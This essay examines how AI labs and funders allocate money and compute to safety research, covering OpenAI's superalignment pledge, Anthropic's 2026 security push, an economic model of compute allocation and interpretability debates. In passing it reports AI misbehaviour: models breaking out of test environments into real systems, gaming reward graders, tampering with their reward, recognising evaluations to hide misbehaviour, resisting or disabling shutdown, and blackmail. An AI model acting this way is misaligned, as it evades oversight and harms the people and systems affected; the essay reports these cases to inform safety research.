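About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, reported that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. In December 2023 the team published research on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute prevented more ambitious projects.

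Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to the allegations. Some sources feared losing their jobs or the company shares they had earned, since OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the agreements. Most sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. One said it had been a problem from the start.

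Their central claim is still credible, because Leike supported it under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into the four-year pledge. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its wider research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, the future director of CAISI.

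The 1% to 2% in the first year is hard to defend as part of a plan to give the team most of its computing in the fourth, because a company following that plan would hardly have disbanded the team after ten months. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a better defence when they argued that the company should learn about safety mainly by testing the models it was building. That is a reasonable view of research, and many safety researchers partly share it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing to a different plan.

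OpenAI's computing pledge would have been easier to enforce if the company had published a yearly minimum, said which chips counted, and let an outsider check. OpenAI also needed to say which teams would give up computing power, because otherwise every team outside safety could defend its share at the next quarterly review.

### How Anthropic moved resources in 2026

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff to safety-related work began in April 2026, three months before the incidents that made its security a public issue. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough for skilled attackers to want to steal, and employees were using many more autonomous AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security,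 reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

The engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the company's models and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers cost $600,000 a year each and stayed for three months, the transfer cost about $22.5 million in staff time, not counting the value of the delayed products. Some of that money paid for ordinary reliability and privacy work rather than safety.

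In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It had been producing tasks faster than its staff could check them, and a model could pass some by cheating, for example by fooling the program that marks the answer. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them.

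On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside tester had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic had mostly missed this danger in its spring security drive because it had concentrated on protecting its own systems and had checked only samples of most test records afterwards.

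Anthropic responded by pausing outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test and alerts a person. It also added pre-release tests of the behaviour behind the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will attack something off limits. The company's August account shows a change in priorities, but the size of that change is unclear because the company hasn't disclosed how many people it moved after July or how much computing the pauses left unused.

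### The reasons for paying

Companies often say that safety helps them sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This fits Tsoy's model, in which firms pay to avoid faults that would drive customers away. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but customers may have wanted more capable models rather than safer ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared less well with its competitors' in practical use, so a company that falls behind on capability also loses sales.

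AI companies also spend on safety because they fear losses. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. A company that might be worth $2 trillion has more to lose than a start-up, which should make its owners more careful. But as Trout pointed out, they can't lose more than the company is worth.

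Governments require some safety work, most clearly through the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment and to having independent auditors assess the controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research. Rules like these are likely to increase spending on testing and records, which an auditor can inspect, but they give a company little reason to fund a ten-year research project that may fail.

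Employees also put pressure on companies. Many Anthropic employees signed a letter in 2026 calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. Researchers who are expensive to replace can threaten to leave, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost trust in its leaders. The threat has limits, though, since OpenAI disbanded Sutskever and Leike's team after they left.

Finally, some founders and staff believe that preventing disaster is the purpose of the company. Amodei gives this reason alongside the commercial one. Outsiders can test it only by looking at what a company does when safety loses money. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. But it also told investors in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was necessary to remain competitive, and Mowshowitz thinks the final version plays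 down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

Fixing reinforcement learning tasks that reward cheating probably pays for itself. A model that learns to fool the marking program may also give customers broken software that appears to work. Anthropic tested the wider danger by training a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved much better before this training. The month of repairs in April may therefore have protected the product as well as the public.

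The superalignment team's research on using a weak model to supervise a strong one doesn't pay for itself, at least for many years. It was meant to prepare for a time when people have to supervise systems that understand more than they do. No customer in 2023 had that problem, and any competitor could read the paper. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to protect such research when computing is scarce.

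### Should customers or capability research give up computing?

A company that uses more computing for safety must use less for something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers, who then get fewer or slower answers from the company's models, with taking it from capability research, which delays stronger models.

In Gan's model, a regulator controls how one company divides its computing. At the start, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. Without intervention, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator wants to make that chance as small as possible without cutting service to customers by more than a set amount or delaying any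 level of capability by more than 12 months.

Three equations describe progress and danger:

*dF/dt* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

*dS/dt* = *σ* × *y*(*s*)

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF/dt*] × e^(−*S*)

In the first, *F* is capability, *K* is total computing, and *x* is the share of computing used for capability research. *K* doubles every six months, and *φ* rises with *F* because stronger models speed up research. Gan sets *ε* at one half, so halving *x* slows progress by about 29%.

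In the second, *S* is safety knowledge, *s* is safety's share of computing and *σ* is how much the company learns each month at the original 5%. Half of that learning needs no special computing, because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

The third equation gives *λ*, the danger at any moment. The term *h* is the risk that comes from a model of a given capability existing, so it adds up over time. The term *k* is the risk of each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives the total hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

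Here is a simple case in which customers pay for all the extra safety computing and the regulator lets them lose 11.5% of the value of their service:

1. The value of the service depends on the square root of the customers' share. An 11.5% loss therefore reduces their share from 45% to 45% × 0.885² = 35.2%.
2. Capability research keeps its 50%, so safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%.
3. Safety computing has almost tripled, but *y* rises only from 1 to 1.36, so the company gains knowledge 36% faster.
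4. Gan sets *σ* at 0.086 a month. After 18 months, *S* is 2.11, compared with 1.55 without the change. The danger at that point is about 43% lower.
5. The improvement is smaller earlier on, when less extra knowledge has accumulated. Over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Customers lose almost ten percentage points of computing in this example, but stronger models arrive exactly when they would have. Suppose the regulator now wants one more point for safety. Taking it from capability research would delay the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Whether that is a better deal depends on what happens to the research computers once the period is over:

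| Source of the extra point | Reduction in total hazard | Service lost | Reduction per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use its computers afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Gan's first proposition explains the hazard column. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn before each dangerous level of capability, but it also means living longer with existing models. With these numbers, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. The result would reverse if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive.

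The second proposition compares that benefit with the service lost. If the research computers can serve customers as soon as the period ends, a delay makes customers wait for a large increase in service, so they lose less if the point is taken from them now. If the computers are unsuitable for serving customers, customers lose less by waiting, and the point should come from capability research. The answer changes when customers' share of computing after the period is 63.5%.

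The third proposition is that capability research becomes the better source as the sacrifice grows. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so each further cut hurts them more. Once the regulator is willing to take about 30% of the value of customers' service, the next point should come from capability research, even if customers could later use all of the computers that research uses now.

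The fourth proposition is that safety computing should be highest at the beginning, relative to what customers get, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows and customers lose less while models are still weak. In the best such plan Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing and is back to 5% when capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose as much as in the simple case, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 51% instead of 57.7%.

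Those probabilities shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements. If the danger starts at 25% instead, the same kind of plan reduces it to about 14%, and the choice between customers and capability research doesn't change. The assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts is more worrying. If the danger continues at full strength after that point, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99% under the regulator's best fixed plan.

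The company's current division of computing matters more for deciding where the extra safety computing should come from. If capability research already gets more than 64%, slowing it slightly loses little time, so the extra should come from there. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of computing spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests research gets a large share, but the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64% and the recommendation might not hold. Estimates for OpenAI also vary, from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

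The larger problem is getting a company to comply. Gan assumes a company with no interests of its own, rivals that only set a deadline, and a regulator that can see how much computing goes to safety. A real company could meet a 15% target by relabelling work it already planned to do, such as training a model to follow instructions. Even Anthropic, which had no target to meet, based its estimate on labels that it describes as a best effort. A regulator would need agreed definitions and access to the company's records before a minimum share had much effect.

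### Money, credits and fellowships for outsiders

Companies also pay some researchers they don't employ. In December 2023 OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It offered universities, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 for a year, half for living expenses and half for computing and research. Five months after announcing the programme, OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, the group most likely to use the recipients' results.

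The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money from several donors, so a researcher paid from it has less reason to worry about offending any one company. But the developers may all dislike the same research, such as work that supports stricter rules for the whole industry. Several companies have also contributed to the British government's Alignment Project, where public officials choose which projects to fund.

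Company fellowships offer less independence but more help. Anthropic's fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, money for computing and advice from the company's staff for several months. This can be a very good way to learn, because the advisers know which experiments have already failed. But a fellow who hopes for a permanent job has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

Other companies offer computing instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for further training of AI models. The maximum grant could pay for the experiments in a project like *ORBIT* six times over. Credits cost a company less than their stated value if its computers would otherwise be idle.

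Thinking Machines suggests research topics close to its own business. The company releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it would benefit from safeguards that survive modification. One suggestion is to train a model in defensive computer security and then measure how much better it becomes at attacking. Another is to estimate the worst harm a motivated attacker could cause with a released model. An honest answer could be bad for the company, which also invites researchers to show that lasting safeguards are impossible. It accepts proposals on other subjects, though applicants will probably read the list as a guide to what it wants.

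Outside researchers could get this money elsewhere, since the two $10 million funds together equal about 1% of what philanthropists expected to give in 2026. Access to the companies' models is much harder to replace. When Anthropic investigated its July incidents, its researchers could rerun the same models with small changes to the test and examine what happened inside them. A university with a large grant but no access could only have read the company's account.

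Independence is also hard to replace. Kahn's sources could describe the superalignment team's shortage because they had worked there, but they spoke anonymously, partly for fear of losing their shares. An outside researcher who needs a company's permission for the next project may be almost as cautious.

In a good arrangement, a foundation or government would pay the researcher and the company would provide the model. Before work begins, the company would agree in writing to let the researcher publish, with a short delay to fix any security flaw. Anthropic plans to work with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, on a review of its incidents. Anthropic could apply the same terms to that review and let METR publish what it was and wasn't allowed to see.

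## Should researchers or the users of AI set the priorities?

Thinking Machines Lab gives researchers computing credits and suggests problems that matter to its own business. ARIA, by contrast, pays for mathematical guarantees that no customer has asked for. People argued about which kind of research deserves support long before AI safety existed.

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush argued that new medicines, weapons and industries depend on basic research, which scientists do to understand nature without a practical goal. He thought that nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful, so the government should pay good scientists and let them choose their own subjects. He also warned that applied research tends to drive out basic research when the two compete for money.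 His report helped lead Congress to create the National Science Foundation in 1950.

Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, thought research could aim at both understanding and usefulness. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he classified projects by whether they seek fundamental understanding and, separately, whether a practical use guides them. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no product in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting that would sell, and cared little about the science behind it. Louis Pasteur pursued both understanding and practical use. He studied fermentation partly because a maker of beet alcohol needed help, and his work helped to found microbiology.

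Four recent safety projects fit Stokes's grid reasonably well. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes one of them, the work on sparse circuits, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The others come from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the same month.

| | No particular use in view | A particular use in view |
|---|---|---|
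| **Seeks general understanding** | Bohr: finding small, complete circuits in specially trained models | Pasteur: finding out how a model registers what it knows, while studying why models make things up |
| **Doesn't seek general understanding** | Stokes gave this square no name: reading Gemini's training records for odd behaviour | Edison: stopping a model from recognising that it is in a test |

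A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers published an explanation of one simple behaviour that involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's group trains new models with far fewer connections, and can explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researchers check a circuit by holding the rest of the network at its average values and testing whether the model still produces the behaviour.

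The project in Pasteur's square found internal signals that switch on when a model recognises someone or something it knows facts about. By changing these signals, the researchers could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know when the question was easy.

The work on test recognition was applied research of the kind Edison did. In 2025, Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests because it had learned to spot them. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference in its internal activity to find a direction associated with being in a test, and subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this without explaining how the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind points out that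 the change could in principle have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

Stokes's example for the unnamed square was a field guide to birds, which records particular things without explaining them. Google DeepMind's team did something similar when it read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. It found signs that the model recognized tests and seemed frustrated, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The team says this work was much less productive before the team had a purpose in mind.

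The grid is less helpful for deciding what to fund. Safety research is meant to prevent harm, so nearly all of it, including Gao's, has a practical purpose. People disagree about how soon the research has to be useful, and whether researchers should have to test their ideas on real systems in the meantime.

### Why researchers might choose better

Nobody can test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist yet. When the AI Security Institute announced its alignment grants, it warned that methods for today's models might stop working on later ones. Gao compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing software by changing settings at random until it runs. The program may keep running, but the programmer doesn't know what will break it. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

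It is also hard to predict which ideas will be useful. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third. Four years later the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. This story is weak evidence, because we rarely hear from scientists who ignored their reviewers and found nothing.

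Interpretability has produced unexpected benefits too. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to led to a better classifier, and discoveries about how language models work internally later helped people design new kinds of model. These examples support Bush's point about unpredictability, but they should worry a safety funder because the unexpected benefits were mostly improvements in AI capabilities.

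Customers don't ask for solutions to problems they haven't encountered. Researchers predicted for years that models would learn to recognise when they were being tested, but Google DeepMind says nobody had seen more than minor signs of it before 2025. A funder that waited for customers to complain would have started work after the tests had become unreliable.

OpenAI uses some of these arguments to explain its $7.5 million contribution to the British government's Alignment Project. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says its staff are well placed to do research that needs leading models and a lot of computing. It sees no such advantage in many other kinds of research, and thinks outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Its examples of useful subjects include cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems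 are to solve).

OpenAI also argues that progress in AI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so someone should do research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped improving. It wants some of this work to be "uncorrelated", so that one wrong assumption doesn't ruin all of it. The argument is persuasive coming from a company whose business depends on today's methods. But it commits OpenAI to fairly little, since outsiders do the speculative work and OpenAI disbanded its own superalignment team within a year.

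### Why deployed systems might be a better guide

Researchers who work on real systems can find out that they are wrong. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown program, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem.

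The researchers read the model's written reasoning instead of building an elaborate theory of machine self-preservation on this result. They found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

Companies are also more likely to use the results of such work. Anthropic used its method for suppressing test recognition when it audited Sonnet 4.5 before release. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that detects a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. It takes little enough compute to monitor a product while people use it, whereas a company may never adopt a much more complicated method.

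AI already harms people. Criminals use it to make fake intimate images, and in 2026 models broke into real computer systems during tests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare AI with aircraft and medicines, whose safety research developed alongside the products. They worry that focusing on extinction discourages engineers who could help and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. They also point out that some technical problems, such as defending a model against deliberately misleading inputs, matter for both present and future systems.

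The people affected by AI should have a say in these priorities even if, like those in the fake images, they aren't customers. Regulators can speak for them, but only about harms that regulators have noticed.

### The argument over pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have debated this question in unusual detail. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal, partly because progress had been disappointing and partly because newer models were doing more interesting things. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the work he wanted instead.

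The team now expects a project to have a goal that would help with advanced AI and a "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models. For example, one group of researchers can train a model to have a secret goal, and a second group can try to discover it. If the second group succeeds, that is some evidence that its method would find hidden goals in more dangerous systems. Researchers should try simple methods first. They can also follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before checking whether their ideas are useful.

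Google DeepMind's team says it has a lot of freedom to pursue what it thinks matters in the long run, and denies the suspicion, which it raises itself, that the company is simply telling its researchers to be useful. It also distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, which aims only to solve problems in current products, because it uses the proxy task to check progress on a future problem. The researchers therefore still choose their own priorities, but they want to test their ideas on real systems.

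Gao replied within days that full understanding was still worth pursuing. A programmer can learn about a faulty program by making it print messages as it runs, but a debugger, which shows exactly what the program is doing, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model could help in the same way when its behaviour fits several explanations, such as honest cooperation and a plan to deceive.

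Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious work can't be tested. Researchers can check whether a circuit explains a behaviour by removing everything else, as his group does. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the group can think of, so it uses easier tests and tries to make them harder over time. Gao admits that few people want to publish a paper that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than the last one. He hopes to see a fully understandable GPT-1, a 2018 model, in the coming years, so he is asking funders to be patient.

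One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was possible, since a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another commenter thought pragmatic tools were also limited, because developers who keep choosing models that pass a lie detector may end up with models that are good at fooling it. A deeper understanding might hold up better because it could show developers what had gone wrong.

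One critic replied to Google DeepMind by arguing that Newton and Darwin could never have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Another researcher answered that most progress comes from smaller improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which also criticises the new approach, concedes that it is hard to win support for slow, uncertain research aimed at understanding when people expect powerful AI soon.

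Google DeepMind's favourite example, Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, also supports its critics' case. The work began when Jack Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made a model think it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. Researchers on another of the team's projects spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found something they could test. Google DeepMind accepts that demanding a test at the start might have ended that project. It replies that Lindsey's team is likely to find something interesting because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to examine each new Anthropic model. A researcher with an older, well-studied model has more reason to set a time limit.

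### What each side gets wrong when it wins

Google DeepMind's history shows how a research field can follow a fashion. In 2024 the team and many other researchers spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can understand each entry. Researchers competed to make the translation more accurate with fewer entries, but nobody knew how accurate it had to be or what a small improvement was worth.

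The team now thinks it learned little from its first six months of this work, but it learned more when it tried to use the dictionaries. Classifiers built from them mostly failed to cope better with unfamiliar data, as the team had predicted they would, and the dictionaries worked poorly for making a model forget things. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, had already objected that most work of this kind wasn't yet trying to be useful.

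Defenders of researcher-led work can reply that the team chose a bad measure, and that the dictionaries were good at finding things nobody was looking for. The signals in Pasteur's square, for instance, came from a sparse autoencoder. Such findings are a good reason to keep some people working on the method, but they don't justify the amount of effort the field put into it, which is why Google DeepMind cut back.

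The shutdown experiment shows how users' priorities can go wrong. Adding a one-sentence instruction fixed Gemini's behaviour, and a product team could reasonably have stopped there. But when the research group Palisade tried the same instruction on OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, some still occasionally resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind suspects that these models treat the shutdown program as a coding puzzle, but can't check because OpenAI doesn't release them. If researchers only made fixes like this, the problem could return in a new form with each new model. They would also neglect problems that customers don't ask anyone to solve, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors.

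The reply is that Palisade found the weakness by testing real models, so researchers can now work on it. Engineering usually improves this way, and the method works as long as people notice failures and survive them. It works much less well if a model behaves properly only when it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Evidence from biomedical research

Azoulay and colleagues studied whether scientists do better work when they have more freedom. A typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years, and scientists needed good results to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chose people instead of projects. It appointed them for five years, usually renewed the appointment at least once, and let them change direction whenever they liked. The first review was lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment got two more years of funding while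 looking for other money.

HHMI chose scientists who were already very successful, so comparing them with ordinary grantees would have been unfair. The study instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prizes early in their careers (393 people, according to MIT News). The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how the two groups' work changed over time.

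In the 2011 version of the paper, HHMI's support increased the number of articles a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning articles cited less, after adjusting for age, than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI's scientists also explored more new topics.

Dividing these estimates suggests, roughly, that the average article's chance of being among the most-cited 1% rose by about 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41), while its chance of being a flop hardly changed (1.35 ÷ 1.39 = 0.97). If that is right, HHMI got many more successes without a higher failure rate, although these measures miss projects that never produced an article.

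HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them prestige and detailed feedback as well as freedom. The study could only partly separate these effects. The blog Nintil suggests the result may be too good to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself isn't sure the model would work beyond a small elite.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the opposite approach, in which a funder tries to move scientists towards its own priorities. The NIH sometimes requests applications on a particular subject. Myers measured how close each subject was to a scientist's previous work and whether the scientist applied. A chart from the American Economic Association shows that scientists were much more likely to apply when the subject was close. Persuading them to change direction even slightly took a lot of money.

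Myers then compared applicants with equally good proposals, some of whom missed out on funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to what the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, according to Myers's summary in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Targeted funding may still have been worth the extra cost, because it seemed to attract more productive scientists.

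These results apply only partly to AI safety. Biologists with complete freedom still have to do experiments, and Capecchi knew within four years that his method worked. Someone developing a theory of future AI systems may not learn whether it is right. HHMI's results support giving excellent researchers time and flexibility, especially for experimental work, but they are little evidence for or against funding theories that nobody can yet test. A five-year appointment is also riskier in a field where the most important systems may arrive before it ends.

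Researchers can probably change direction more easily in AI safety than in biology. A biologist may have to replace equipment and retrain a laboratory, while an interpretability researcher can often try a new problem with the same computers and much of the same code. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its whole approach in about a year. Mathematicians who have spent decades on another subject may be harder to redirect, and Myers's results suggest that a short grant won't keep them in AI safety for long.

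### What experts chose when someone asked them

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits. The survey therefore shows what researchers thought was useful, which may differ from what users of AI wanted.

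Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. One was for importance, meaning how far a solution would reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. The other was for tractability, meaning whether another $10 million over two years would produce clear progress. The researchers multiplied the averages to get a measure of promise:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
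|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities will emerge in larger models | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |

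Practical areas ranked highly. Nine of the top 15 involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while traditional theories of machine learning ranked near the bottom. But only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting new abilities, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5. The result for finding missed abilities is much more reliable because it rests on 16 ratings.

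The questions also favoured work that pays off quickly. Understanding how models reason got a perfect score for importance, again from only three people, but it came joint twelfth because respondents doubted that $10 million and two years would be enough. They had similar doubts about several kinds of computer security, such as controlling who can reach a model and protecting its supply chain. Companies need solutions to these practical problems now. Users therefore want some of the slowest and most expensive research, and a funder that avoids long projects will neglect it along with the theory.

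### Where the sides really disagree

Both sides want research to be useful eventually, and both want to fund a mixture. Gao values empirical tests. Google DeepMind wants some of the field to pursue pure curiosity, but thinks researchers already do too much of this because they enjoy it. Its argument is about what an additional researcher should do, but its critics often respond as if it had told everyone to stop curiosity-driven research.

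The most important disagreement is about how different future systems will be, and how likely theoretical work is to succeed if they are very different. Some made-up odds show how much this matters. Suppose a funder can make ten grants, and there is a 30% chance that today's models are a poor guide to the dangerous ones. Each empirical project has a 20% chance of success if today's models are a good guide and none if they aren't. A theoretical project is less likely to succeed, but its chances are the same in both cases. The table shows the chance that at least one of the ten projects succeeds:

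| Theoretical projects out of ten | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.1% |

If theoretical projects have a 10% chance of success, the funder should give them six of the ten grants. Each is less likely to succeed than an empirical project, but the empirical projects all fail together if their shared assumption is wrong. OpenAI has this danger in mind when it asks for uncorrelated work. If theoretical projects have only a 5% chance, one grant is enough. Gao and Nanda could agree on the arithmetic and still recommend very different budgets, because nobody knows whether the chance is closer to 10% or 5%.

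They might also disagree about what success means. Some researchers would be happy with imperfect methods that together make a catastrophe much less likely. One of Google DeepMind's critics wants methods that people can know will work before relying on them. Someone who thinks imperfect methods are likely to fail together, or to do harm by creating false confidence, will see less value in improving them one at a time.

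The argument that researchers must understand a fix before trusting it will look weaker if the method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 still works on models several generations later. The evidence so far is mixed, since the realistic audits described earlier fooled Sonnet 4.6 more often than the more capable Opus 4.8.

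## How funding has shaped what gets studied

Funders influence research mostly by changing which projects researchers can afford, since they rarely tell researchers what to work on. This influence is hard to measure. If papers on a subject multiply after a funder starts paying for it, the money may have drawn researchers in, or the funder may have noticed that they were already moving there.

### How money reaches the choice of problem

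Funders influence research before anyone applies for a grant, because they also pay to train future applicants. Someone who has spent months learning interpretability will probably propose an interpretability project. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* credits graduates of programmes such as MATS and the Astra Fellowship with contributions to interpretability and evaluation. MATS alone trains more than 100 people a year.

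The wording of a call for proposals narrows the choice further. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call, set conditions within each research area. Projects on inputs that make a model break its developer's rules had to study cases where the model competently pursued a forbidden goal, not ones where it merely misunderstood a request. The funder preferred studies of AI agents over studies of chatbots, and studies of accidental failures over studies of deliberate attacks. A researcher with a good project on chatbots that misread instructions had to change it or seek funding elsewhere.

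Some researchers change only how they describe their work. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed a doctoral student for *Studying People to Study AI* who planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered to the student while the thesis still looked like ordinary AI research. The student was trying to satisfy an adviser, but an applicant can do the same with a funder, and the grant database would then show a change of topic when only the description had changed.

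Grant renewals favour work that produces something on schedule. Another of Bo's interviewees had a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to building benchmarks, because work on a benchmark produces a good result in a few months. A researcher whose grant is about to end has the same reason to switch, even if the funder never asks for benchmarks.

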